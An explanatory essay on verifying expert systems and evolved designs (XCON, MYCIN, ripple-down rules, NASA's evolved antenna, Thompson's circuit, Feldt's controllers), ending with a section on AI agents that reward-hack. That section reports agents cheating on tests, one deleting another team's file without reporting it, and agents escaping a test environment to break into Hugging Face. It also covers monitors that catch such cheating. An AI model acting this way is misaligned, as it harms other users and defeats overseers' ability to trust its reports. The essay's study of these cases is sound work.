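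### From DuPont's plant to a commercial product

Chemical companies had tried automatic diagnosis before PRODIAG. The FALCON project at the University of Delaware developed a fault analyser for a DuPont adipic acid plant in Victoria, Texas. Two of its researchers, Richard Fickelscherer and Daniel Chester, later turned their method into a commercial product, FALCONEER. Their Control Engineering article, *Diagnosing faults in engineering models*, explains the reasoning. Engineers write equations for normal operation, the program checks them against sensor readings, and the pattern of equations that fail points to the fault.

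In an invented example, pipes A and B should carry 40 and 60 litres a minute into pipe C, which fills a tank. The meters on A and B show those figures, but the meter on C shows 90, while the tank is filling at 100.

| Equation | Readings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flow in A + flow in B = flow in C | 40 + 60 and 90 | Fails |
| Flow in C = rate at which the tank fills | 90 and 100 | Fails |
| Flow in A + flow in B = rate at which the tank fills | 40 + 60 and 100 | Holds |

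If only one thing has gone wrong, it must be the meter on C, because that meter appears in both equations that fail and not in the one that holds. The last equation follows from the other two, but checking it separately is useful because it leaves out the suspect meter. FALCONEER generates many such combinations of equations automatically.

If the tank is instead filling at 90, the second equation holds and the other two fail. The meter on A or B could be wrong, or water could be leaking out before it reaches the meter on C. The program lists all these explanations and leaves the operator to investigate. Fickelscherer and Chester prefer this to waiting until the fault is bad enough to identify with certainty.

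They say the method proved competent at DuPont's plant and at an FMC chemical plant in Tonawanda, New York, but give no count of faults found, faults missed or false alarms. Lenz, Fickelscherer and Chester (2004) describe a more formal trial in *Solutions for Information Overload from Process Control Systems*. A power company gave them six months of data containing problems it already knew about, without telling them what the problems were. They took about four days to set up and test a system with 44 sensor inputs and 47 equations, from which the program generated about 7,700 diagnostic rules.

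Lenz and colleagues report that the program correctly judged the instruments to be accurate about 99% of the time and the equipment to be under control about 96% of the time. These figures mainly reflect the power plant's reliability. Most instruments work nearly all the time, so a program that rated every reading as good could produce similar figures without finding a fault. Lenz and colleagues, who were selling the program, add that it identified the significant faults, which matters much more, but they do not say how many there were.

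Another difficulty is that FMC's application had about 60,000 rules, far too many for an expert to read. Fickelscherer and Chester argue that an engineer needs to check only the equations, about 30 in FMC's case, because the program always generates logically correct rules from them. This is an advantage over writing thousands of rules by hand, but someone must still show that the equations and the program that turns them into rules are correct.

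### When operators approve everything

Stanley reported in 1992 that some expert systems in industrial plants already adjusted valves or the targets of conventional controllers without human approval, and he listed emergency shutdown among the proven applications. He called many other systems "grey" because an operator remained involved but "routinely" approved their recommendations. He expected many advisory systems to become automatic as people gained confidence in them. Stanley had reason to present expert systems favourably, since he worked for Gensym, which sold a tool for building them.

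Rule-based control came early to cement kilns. *Expert systems in on line process control and fault diagnosis*, a thesis, explains that engineers used it because they could not build accurate numerical models of the kilns. Where experienced operators had controlled a process by hand, their habits could supply the rules, and the expert system then replaced their judgement, not just a conventional controller.

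Companies had a financial incentive to go further. DuPont reported that it routinely earned returns of up to ten to one on its expert systems, and Monsanto put the benefit of its first online system at $250,000 a year. A plant could also reduce its staff's role without giving the expert system any control. At FMC, the fault analyser only raised alerts, but the company trusted its checks enough to run the ordinary control system on full automatic more often. If the analyser missed a faulty sensor, fewer people would be watching for the consequences.

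Stanley's grey area supports the folklore Rushby had reported about people who rely completely on a decision aid. A company could check its operators by putting a few wrong recommendations into a training simulator and counting how many the operators reject.

### Rules in other industries

Some government bodies treated expert systems as a new problem that needed its own handbook. The Federal Highway Administration's *Verification, Validation and Evaluation of Expert Systems* (1995) said that most such systems were not adequately tested and that this was slowing their adoption in transport. It was a draft for comment and imposed no requirements. Its main method was to divide a rule base into smaller parts, prove that each part was complete and consistent, and combine the proofs.

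A system with 20 yes-or-no inputs has 1,048,576 possible input combinations. If the rules first reduce four groups of five inputs to one yes-or-no answer each, and then combine the four answers, a checker needs to examine only 4 × 32 + 16 = 144 combinations. This reduction is valid only if no rule uses inputs from more than one group, so engineers have to check that first.

The handbook's team tried the method on PAMEX, a system of 327 rules for managing road maintenance. Working mainly with pen and paper, they found programming errors that neither PAMEX's developers nor its users had known about. Nobody had deliberately planted errors for the team to find, so the number they missed is unknown.

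Aviation had no separate category for expert systems. DO-178B, the guidance that the industry adopted in 1992, covered all airborne software and set its demands by how a failure could affect the aircraft, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect on safety). At the stricter levels, developers had to trace code to written requirements and measure how much of it their tests had run. About half the expert systems in NASA and IBM's survey had no documented requirements, so they would have failed the first of these demands. Code coverage is also a poor measure of how well a rule base has been tested. If the rules are stored as data, tests that fire only a few of them may run every line of the inference engine and leave hundreds of rules untested.

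The functional safety standard IEC 61508 did single out AI. It has four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. Its first edition, from around 2000, gave no recommendation for or against AI-based fault correction at level 1 and marked it "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4. Engineers could still use the technique at those levels if they justified it. At the same three levels, the standard recommended the safety bag, which in ELEKTRA was built from if-then rules. The reason for the difference seems to be that a fault corrector chooses a new action while the plant is running, whereas a safety bag can only block one.

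In 1989 the US Food and Drug Administration drafted a policy that would have left many decision aids largely unregulated if a competent person could intervene before the output affected a patient. Congress put a narrower version into law in 2016. Under that law, certain software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if those professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption. MYCIN could meet the review condition fairly easily because it could show a doctor the rules behind its advice. A learned model has no such rules, so its developers need another way to let the doctor check its reasoning.

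European aviation authorities kept a similar distinction for machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper separates systems that assist people, systems that work with them as a team, and systems that act with little or no human oversight. Such categories are useful only if they describe what people do in practice. Stanley's operators were officially supervising an adviser, but they routinely approved its recommendations, so a regulator would have had good reason to assess the system as an automatic controller.

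## Why did tested expert systems fail or fade in use?

MYCIN did as well as Stanford's specialists in a blinded test, yet no hospital used it routinely. Other expert systems went into daily use and then became expensive to keep correct, or disappeared when a hospital replaced its computers. Testing at delivery could not have prevented most of this. Rules went out of date, people worked in ways the testers had not tried, and companies stopped developing the tools that checked the rules.

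### Rules that went out of date

MYCIN's developers stopped active research on it in late 1978 and kept it for demonstrations and student projects. They report in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that its knowledge of antibiotics was badly out of date within five years. Drug companies had introduced third-generation cephalosporins, which act against many kinds of bacteria and are less toxic than older drugs, and their arrival changed the best treatment for several common infections. MYCIN's rules were still consistent with each other, so a rule checker would have found nothing new, but a panel of specialists in 1983 would probably have marked down many answers that the 1979 panel accepted.

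The best record of the work needed to keep an expert system's rules current comes from XCON, whose errors cost money rather than lives. XCON, at first called R1, configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. It took a customer's order, added any missing parts and worked out how to arrange the 90 or so components. Digital kept changing its products, so the rules had to change too.

| Date | Rules in XCON | Stage |
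|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Version delivered for testing |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten in a newer rule language |
| December 1980 | 850 | In use, with new functions |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Covers all VAX-11 computers made in the US |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules change every year |

The figures for 1979 and 1980 come from *The Formative Years* (1981) by John McDermott, who wrote the first version of XCON at Carnegie Mellon University. The last row comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen. Changing half of 6,200 rules a year amounts to about 60 rules a week. Soloway and colleagues considered XCON's performance satisfactory but found it increasingly hard to change, and Digital was already writing a successor in a language designed for easier maintenance.

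The first version had taken less than one person-year to build. Digital planned a group of 12 people to maintain it for the first year alone. Polit, writing from inside the company in *R1 And Beyond*, adds that the group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over. He thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

### How one change spreads

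Adding a rule to a rule-based system could change its results even when the existing rules stayed the same. Advocates of rule languages promised that a programmer could add a rule without changing the others, and McDermott found this largely true of XCON in 1980, when two major new functions required almost no changes to existing rules. But according to *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method*, adding rules to such systems "invariably affected" how they had performed before.

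XCON's rule language shows one way this happens. When several rules applied, the engine preferred the one that matched more facts, on the assumption that it was written for a more specific situation. Take three invented rules:

```
1. disk_drive                 → main_cabinet
2. disk_drive ∧ large_order   → extra_cabinet
3. main_cabinet               → short_cable
```

Suppose rules 1 and 3 have worked for a year, and somebody adds rule 2 because the drive in one large order did not fit. Rule 2 then overrides rule 1 for every large order, even those whose drive used to fit. Rule 3 also stops applying to those orders, so they lose their cable. The person who added rule 2 was thinking about cabinets and had no reason to look at the rules for cables.

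A full check after each week's changes might have caught some of these effects, but tools such as KB-Reducer were often too slow for that.

Adding rules one at a time also left XCON with several rules where one would do. When McDermott's group rewrote it in 1980, they removed about 150 rules by cutting duplication and simplifying the method. Duplicate rules make later changes riskier, because someone who updates one copy may not know about the other.

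### Ripple-down rules

Paul Compton and his colleagues in Sydney built an expert system for thyroid tests that grew to about 650 rules and became hard to maintain. They dealt with this problem through a method called ripple-down rules, which restricts where a new rule can go. An expert corrects a wrong answer by attaching an exception to the rule that produced it, and the system keeps the case that prompted each rule.

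This invented example uses TSH, a hormone that rises when the thyroid is underactive, and thyroxine, the usual treatment:

```
1. TSH high → "underactive thyroid"                    (patient A)
   except
   2. takes thyroxine → "dose may be too low"          (patient B)
      except
      3. started under 6 weeks ago → "repeat later"    (patient C)
```

Before rule 3 existed, the system warned patient C's doctor that the dose might be too low. The pathologist saw that this was wrong because C had only just started treatment. The system then showed him patient B, whose case had led to rule 2, and prompted him to pick a difference between the two. He chose the starting date, which became the condition of rule 3.

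The engine tries rule 3 only after rules 1 and 2 have both applied, so rule 3 cannot change the report for anyone who has normal TSH or does not take thyroxine. Patient B's report also stays the same, because the new condition has to be false for B. However, rule 3 may replace correct reports from rule 2 for other patients who started treatment recently, and the comparison with B would not reveal these cases.

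When the group rebuilt the thyroid system this way, it needed about 550 simpler rules, and the rate of adding them rose from about two a day to ten an hour. Some of that increase in speed probably came from doing the job a second time, since the experts already knew which distinctions mattered.

PEIRS, a system for interpreting laboratory results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney, was a better test because its rules were new. A staff pathologist added more than 950 rules in nine months, about five each working day, as part of his ordinary work and without needing programming skills. The rules covered thyroid tests, blood gases and several other groups of tests. The system's weakness was that the pathologist had to enter the same rule in more than one place when a report needed several comments.

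Ripple-down rules make a correction safer, but somebody still has to notice the wrong answer. If a new drug made hundreds of old conclusions wrong at once, the pathologist would have to correct them as the cases arrived. But PEIRS went out of use because the hospital installed a new information system that could not send it cases or receive its comments.

The method remained in use after PEIRS in a commercial product, RippleDown. Its vendor, Beamtree (2023), describes a study of 185 RippleDown rule bases in 12 laboratories, which processed more than 7.5 million reports in six months of 2011. The laboratories released 85.4% of the reports without a person checking them. The study is good evidence that pathologists can maintain many rule bases at once, but it does not show how many of the unchecked reports were correct.

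### When use differed from the test

Digital had tested XCON before relying on it. In late 1979 six experts examined its output for 50 recent orders, spending about an hour on most of them. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and recommended regular use. People at Digital expected that XCON would soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly. But between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders.

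The two results are closer than they look. McDermott sorted the reports into five classes of similar size. XCON was not at fault in two of them, where somebody had entered the order wrongly or misunderstood the output. The other three (wrong component data, wrong rules and missing rules) would come to about 24% of orders. Twelve mistakes in 50 orders is also 24%, if no order contained more than one.

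The test seems to have measured XCON's accuracy fairly well, and the mistake was to expect 90% once the programmers had fixed those 12 errors. New orders needed rules that the first 50 had not needed. Orders were also becoming more complex, which may have offset some of the improvement. Preece blames the tests' poor coverage, and McDermott agrees that XCON had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

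One complaint about XCON was that some of its correct diagrams didn't help the people building the machines. About a fifth of orders left out necessary parts, and XCON added them, as Digital had wanted. But the factory's practice was to assemble what it could and ask the customer about the rest, so it needed a diagram without the added parts. Once the developers learned of this, they changed XCON to configure such orders a second time, leaving out any component that needed a missing part. The change took less than a month of one person's time.

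MYCIN's developers foresaw this kind of trouble and never tried the program in a clinic. A doctor would have had to find a terminal, log on and type answers to questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. The doctor could not enter an important fact until the program asked for it. On a busy day the shared computer might have taken 30 minutes to an hour over one consultation. The developers also doubted that doctors wanted help, since most seemed satisfied with the way they chose antibiotics.

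These were predictions, because doctors never had the chance to reject MYCIN in routine work. The developers had other reasons to stop. Two of the project's specialists were leaving Stanford, money for a larger rule base was hard to raise, and the team had become more interested in the computer science problems that MYCIN had exposed. Preece lists MYCIN as a system that failed because nobody evaluated it in the field. A field trial would have been useful, but MYCIN's developers already knew that consultations were slow, and they lacked the means to fix this.

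### What doctors said they wanted

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible requirements for a computer adviser, from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). Some of the average ratings were:

| Requirement | Rating |
|---|---|
| Explains its decisions to the physician | 1.42 |
| Is available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Takes little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
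| Never makes an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never makes an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |

Eighty-five of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing, and only 41% of those invited from outside the course replied. The whole sample may therefore have been unusually favourable to computers, although these ratings did not differ between the subgroups.

The physicians' answers fit MYCIN's history poorly. MYCIN could already explain its reasoning, the ability they rated highest, and although it made errors, they said they could accept errors. Its developers gave the effort it required from users as one of the main reasons for not introducing it, but the physicians ranked low effort ninth out of 15. People who have never used a system may not be able to predict what would make them stop using it.

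ONCOCIN's developers watched how the clinic worked before they designed the program. Doctors there already filled in a paper form for each chemotherapy patient, so the developers put a similar form on the screen and let doctors complete it in any order. While they typed, the program worked out a treatment, which they could accept or change. Doctors spent five to seven minutes at the terminal per visit, and half an hour's training was enough. ONCOCIN went into limited use in May 1981.

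### Following advice and ignoring it

Once an advisory system is quick and convenient, its safety depends partly on whether people reject its bad advice. Rushby could cite only folklore on this. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran a controlled experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), in which students performed a simulated flying task and had to respond to events shown on gauges. Some also had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. These students knew that the gauges were always right and that the computer was very reliable but not perfect.

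When the computer failed to report an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working without it. When the computer recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

The percentages may not carry over, because the students were not pilots and the computer was not a medical or industrial expert system. The students did not rely on the computer completely, contrary to the folklore, but they let most of its bad recommendations through even with correct information in front of them. If operators did the same, an adviser that was wrong in 3% of cases would lead to wrong actions in about 2%.

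Doctors also often ignored advice. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review of studies by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety warnings. Many of those decisions were reasonable, because a warning can be true in general but irrelevant to the patient. But a doctor who dismisses nine warnings in ten may dismiss an important one out of habit.

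### What happened to the checking tools

The tools for checking rule bases also had maintenance problems. By about 1993 Lockheed had given up on EVA, which was hard to move to other computers, and was considering letting another company rewrite it in C. AT&T never put its own tool, KB-Reducer, into operational use. Boeing used KB-Reducer operationally and found a variety of faults in seven of its own systems, but the developers there thought it took too many resources to run and wanted a version that would check only what had changed.

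General-purpose tools had to translate each rule base into their own format. COVER, for example, needed a separate converter for each of four languages. Similarly, Preece found no evidence that anyone had used general-purpose programs for generating test cases, although programs written for one system had been used in practice.

ScriptGen, one of the specialised programs, was written for ONCOCIN and had little use without it. A test case could be a course of treatment with 20 measurements at each of 10 visits, and inventing those 200 values by hand was tedious. ScriptGen generated plausible courses from its own knowledge of the treatment plans. When researchers seeded ten errors suggested by an expert, its tests found five. It was poor at finding faults in rule bases with redundant rules, because a second rule can supply the right answer and hide the faulty one.

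Much of the research also addressed different problems from those that damaged MYCIN and XCON. Preece points out that most of it was done in university computer science departments, where formal methods were a more common subject than experiments with users. A consistency checker could not have detected that a new antibiotic had become available, that a terminal was slow, or how the factory handled incomplete orders.

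### Decline or migration

The dates only loosely support one explanation for the end of this research, that it declined with the market for expert systems. Sales of the specialised computers that ran many of these systems collapsed around 1987. American researchers began holding workshops on verification and validation at the national AI conference in 1988. A European symposium met every two years from 1991 and seems to have ended with its fifth meeting, in Oslo in 1999. All five studies that measured how many faults the methods found also came after the collapse. Public bodies such as NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission paid for some of the work, which may have kept it going after commercial interest fell.

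The other explanation is that the checks moved into different products. AT&T, which had no operational use for KB-Reducer, provides an early example. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes PROSE, which configured telephone equipment, some of which changed almost as fast as Digital's products. PROSE's developers wrote its knowledge in C-Classic, a language that checks descriptions for contradictions during normal operation. If one statement limits a shelf to seven circuit packs and another requires eight, the developer gets an error message without needing a separate tool.

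This convenience came from restricting the language. C-Classic had no general way to express "or" or "not", which kept its reasoning fast enough to use all the time. KB-Reducer, which accepted less restricted rules, sometimes ran for days. Wright and colleagues report that the restrictions caused no major problems for their products, and that product experts could read the descriptions and correct them during code reviews.

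C-Classic belonged to the description logics, a family that later became the basis of the Web Ontology Language, a 2004 standard for defining the concepts in a field and their relationships. Software for that language can report a concept that nothing could belong to, such as "pregnant male patient" if the author has declared the two incompatible. EVA had used the same kind of declaration. ILOG's JRules, a product for maintaining business rules such as who qualifies for a loan, could report redundant rules, conflicting rules and missing cases.

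These examples support the second explanation for consistency checks, though they do not show that the same researchers moved or that EVA and KB-Reducer directly influenced the later products. The explanation fits the rest of the field less well. Grading programs against specialists began in medicine and continued there. Checking that rules are still true cannot be built into a language as consistency checks can, because the information comes from outside the rule base. RippleDown's users solved that problem by having a pathologist read the reports the system held back and add rules when something was wrong.

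## How was an evolved design shown to be fit for use?

An evolved design has no rules for a specialist to read and no designer who can explain it, so evidence that it works has to come from measurement. Measurements are useful only if the design will behave much the same way in conditions nobody measured. An antenna that NASA evolved and flew in 2006 met this requirement, but a circuit from ten years earlier began to make mistakes when its inventor opened the laboratory windows.

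### NASA's evolved antenna

In March 2006, NASA launched Space Technology 5, a group of three satellites of about 25 kilograms each, to test equipment for future missions. Carlisle and Webb, in *Space Technology 5*, report that each satellite had one antenna on the top and one on the bottom so that it could communicate in nearly every direction. One antenna was conventional, and the other was a wire shape that an evolutionary search had designed.

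NASA could state exactly what it wanted from an antenna, which is rarely possible for an expert system. The fitness function combined two quantities. The first was gain, which measures how strongly the antenna transmits in a given direction. The second was the voltage standing wave ratio, which shows how much of the signal bounces back from the antenna instead of leaving it. If a fraction r of the wave's amplitude bounces back, the ratio is

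(1 + r) / (1 − r)

A perfect antenna has a ratio of 1. At a ratio of 2, r is one third, and because power depends on the square of the amplitude, one ninth of the power is lost. A simulator calculated the gain and the ratio for each candidate, so the search could compare thousands of shapes without anyone building them.

According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the team ran two evolutionary algorithms that represented antennas differently and used different fitness functions, then built the best design from each. While these were going through flight-qualification tests, NASA changed the planned orbit from a long, stretched one above the equator to a much lower one over the poles, which changed the antenna requirements. The team made small changes to the algorithms, mostly to the fitness functions, and had two new prototypes built and tested within a month.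 NASA approved one of them for the mission. The conventional antenna flew with a beam shape its designers had developed for the old orbit.

The antenna went through the same qualification as everything else on board. NASA fully tested each component before installing it, then tested the complete satellites for vibration, shock, electromagnetic interference, and heat and cold in a vacuum. Measuring a real antenna was especially important because the search had scored only simulated ones. If the simulator had contained an error, the search might have chosen a shape that scored well only because of that error, and the measurements would have revealed the difference between simulated and real performance.

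An antenna is also easy to test thoroughly. It has no memory, so its response to a signal does not depend on earlier signals. The gain of a small antenna changes gradually with direction, so measurements taken every few degrees are good evidence about the directions in between, whereas tests of an inference engine give no such assurance about untested inputs.

Carlisle and Webb report that the evolved antennas performed very well throughout the three-month mission, and that they were more efficient than the conventional ones and easier to build reliably. The flight was a fairly low-risk test because each satellite had a conventional antenna on its other side. If an evolved antenna had performed poorly, NASA would probably have lost some contact time but not the satellite.

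### A circuit that depended on its surroundings

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit directly on a chip, without a simulator. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells that software can connect in different ways. Thompson used 100 of the cells and described each candidate circuit with a string of 1,800 bits. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

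Telling the two tones apart would be easy with a clock to time the signal, but Thompson did not provide one. Each cell reacted within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones. To score a candidate, the computer loaded it onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured how much the average output differed between the two. With 50 candidates per generation, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation produced 5 volts whatever the input. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit distinguished the tones with no visible error.

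Thompson then looked for cells that he could hold at a fixed value without affecting the result. He could fix all but 32. Some of those 32 had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse, in one case severely. A circuit diagram would therefore not have shown how the circuit worked. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

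The circuit tolerated some change. It gave the correct steady output for any tone below 1.6 kHz or above 4.5 kHz, although the search had used only two frequencies. It also worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C the chip had experienced during the search, but began to fail outside that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, the output for one tone occasionally dropped to 0 volts. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the windows, the output for the other tone occasionally jumped to 5 volts.

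Thompson also moved the circuit to a different part of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new position, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. He did not try a second chip, but he expected problems because no two chips have exactly the same delays and capacitances.

Conventional designers avoid this problem by using only part of what a chip can do. They treat each cell as a logic gate, synchronize the gates with a clock, and limit how parts of the circuit affect each other. Thompson points out that they need these limits because nobody could calculate all the physical interactions on a chip. The limits also make testing much more informative. A manufacturer can guarantee that every chip of a given type will behave as logic within a stated temperature range, so a design that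 works on one chip should work on another. Thompson's search was free to ignore the limits, and it found a remarkably small circuit that the manufacturer's guarantee did not cover.

To keep circuits from becoming tailored to a single chip, Thompson proposed scoring every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He thought this would probably produce circuits that worked on any chip of that type, but he could not be certain because no search could include every combination of conditions. An engineer would still need to test the result on chips not used in the search, since a circuit could become tailored to the ten that were.

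### Eighty ways to stop an aircraft

A program too unreliable to use alone might still be useful in a group. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority's answer. This multiplies the development cost, and programmers with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) proposed evolving the versions instead, since a computer can produce many cheaply and an engineer can force them to differ by changing the search settings.

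He tested the idea on a controller for a machine that stops aircraft on a runway. The aircraft catches a cable attached to two drums of tape, and the controller sets the brake pressure every 10 metres. The controller had to stop aircraft weighing 4 to 25 tonnes and arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second. Each aircraft had to stop within 335 metres, without overloading the cable or the aircraft's structure and without subjecting the pilot to more than 2.8 g.

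Feldt varied eight settings, including which mathematical functions the programs could use and how the search chose its test landings. He ran 16 combinations of settings five times each, which produced 80 programs in five days without human help. Each search tested every candidate on only 25 simulated landings. Feldt then ran the best program from each search on 10,000 landings, spread evenly over the allowed weights and speeds.

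On average, the programs broke at least one limit, and so failed, on 1,299 of the 10,000 landings. The worst failed on 3,609 and the best on 392. Even the best program's failure rate, about 4%, is far too high for a system on which a pilot's safety depends. The programs would be useful only if they failed on different landings, so that a vote among them could correct the failures.

### Why a vote may not help

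Suppose three programs each fail on 500 of 10,000 cases, or 5%. If they fail independently, any two of them will fail together on 0.05 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 25 cases. The vote goes wrong when at least two fail, and the probability of that is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or about 73 cases in 10,000. Voting has removed roughly six failures out of seven.

Now suppose that 9,000 of the cases are so easy that no program fails on them, and that every program has a 50% chance of failing on each of the other 1,000.

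| | Independent failures | Failures only on hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 500 | 500 |
| Two given programs fail together | 25 | 250 |
| The majority vote fails | 73 | 500 |

Each program is as reliable as before, but the vote is now no more reliable than a single program. The correlation between the failures of any two programs has risen from 0 to 0.47, where 1 would mean they always failed together. If each program failed on 80% of the hard cases, the majority would be wrong on about 90% of them, so voting would be less reliable than using a single program.

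None of Feldt's landings caused all 80 programs to fail, but 22 caused 79 of them to fail. The programs tended to fail with light, fast aircraft, with aircraft carrying the most energy, and near the structural limits that the specification set for particular weights and speeds. Among the ten best programs, every pair had a correlation of at least 0.55.

These ten programs failed on 554 landings on average. If three such programs had failed independently, their vote would have failed on about 89. Feldt tried all 120 groups of three and found that voting was more reliable than the group's best member in only 41. The largest improvement was from 559 failures to 444, but the best single program had only 392. Some of the other programs failed on quite different landings, but they mostly came from settings that produced poor controllers.

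Changing the settings did make the programs more diverse. In 64% of Feldt's 2,400 comparisons, a pair of programs from different settings differed more than a pair from the same settings. He calculated that this would almost never happen by chance, but that overstates the evidence because the comparisons reused the same 80 programs and so were not independent. His voting results may be too pessimistic because he compared only the outcomes of whole landings. A vote every 10 metres could correct two programs that made their mistakes at different moments.

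Voting also does not protect against an error that all the programs share. All 80 had evolved in the same simulator, which left out the delay in the hydraulics and the stretching of the tape. Feldt warned that an error in such a simulator would affect every version. In the railway system ELEKTRA, the safety bag had a different specification from the program it checked, which reduced the risk of a shared error.

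### Formulas in chemical plants

Dow Chemical used evolved programs where engineers could keep checking them. Measuring some quantities that plant operators care about, such as the concentration of a chemical in a product, may require slow laboratory analysis. Dow's engineers used genetic programming to find formulas that estimate such quantities continuously from temperatures, pressures and flows. They preferred a short formula to a slightly more accurate long one because a process engineer can read it and judge whether it makes physical sense, and because it is less likely to give absurd answers outside the range of the original data.

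Unlike with Thompson's circuit and Feldt's controllers, the laboratory can keep analysing samples after the formula is in use, which regularly gives the plant correct answers to check it against. If the formula becomes less accurate as equipment ages, these checks will show it, and the engineers can run the search again with newer data. But the plant can check the formula only as often as it analyses samples, so a formula that goes wrong during a sudden disturbance may mislead operators for hours. This kind of evidence is therefore better suited to quality control than to an emergency shutdown. The published accounts of Dow's success also come mainly from its own engineers.

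### When a high score means nothing

In all of these projects, the search selected whatever scored well. Thompson discovered early on that a useless circuit could do so. His fitness function was

fitness = (1/10) × |k₁S₁ − k₂S₁₀|

where S₁ and S₁₀ are the total outputs measured during the 1 kHz and 10 kHz tones. When he set both constants to 1, circuits that simply passed their input straight to their output received a small positive score, because the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones. The search got stuck on these circuits. Thompson had to adjust the constants, which ended up differing by only about 0.7%, until such circuits scored zero.

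*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts of similar surprises. It compares evolution to a genie that grants a request literally, in a way nobody intended. One account comes from Feldt's work on stopping aircraft. Some controllers received perfect scores by applying an enormous braking force. The number was too large for the computer to store, so the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero and treated it as harmless to the pilot and the cable.

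In another account, researchers used GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them, on a program that sometimes sorted a list of numbers incorrectly. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because it had no numbers out of order.

More tests of the same kind would not have caught either error. A program that returns an empty list would pass every test that checks only the order of the numbers. It could also be proved to always give output in order, so researchers who built proofs into the fitness function still had to state the right requirement. The missing requirement here is that the output must contain the same numbers as the input. Feldt's controllers could have exploited the same simulator fault in 10,000 landings. Somebody had to look at what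 the controllers were doing or measure it in another way.

Fitness functions are especially vulnerable because they usually have to give partial credit, which helps a search to progress but also rewards behaviour that does not meet the requirement. Thompson's earlier experiments scored only whether the output was above or below the threshold for logic, and they failed because the search had no small improvements to build on. Feldt gave a smaller penalty to a controller that nearly stopped the aircraft than to one that barely slowed it. The final acceptance test does not have to guide a search, so it can be strict, and it should use different measurements from the fitness function wherever possible. NASA's engineers did this by testing real antennas after the search had scored simulated ones.

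### AI agents that cheat on their tasks

Developers of AI agents have a similar problem, which they call reward hacking. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by itself, for example by writing and running code. Developers train agents partly by rewarding successful results, and an agent can learn to get the reward without doing the task.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published test results for 20 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports some of the other results, including the two worst:

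| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The range shows that a capable model need not cheat often. Small differences near the top mean less. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. The repetitions show how consistently a model behaves in the same situation, but 25 scenarios are a small sample of the work people give to agents.

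Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also broader than the loopholes in Lehman and colleagues' collection. It includes both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In an example from Faisal, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. This resembles GenProg's empty list because the agent met the stated goal but violated an unstated one, though it could also be carelessness.

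An incident from July 2026 is a clearer parallel. InternetUA reports that a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. They were pursuing a high score instead of showing the skill the test was supposed to measure.

Detecting such behaviour is harder than noticing an empty list. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes using a language model as a monitor, which reads the full record of an agent's reasoning and actions and marks any step that breaks the rules or goes outside the task. The institute checked the monitor against examples of cheating that people had identified. It treats the measured rates of cheating as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. A low rate is therefore convincing evidence that cheating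 is rare only if the monitor finds most of it.

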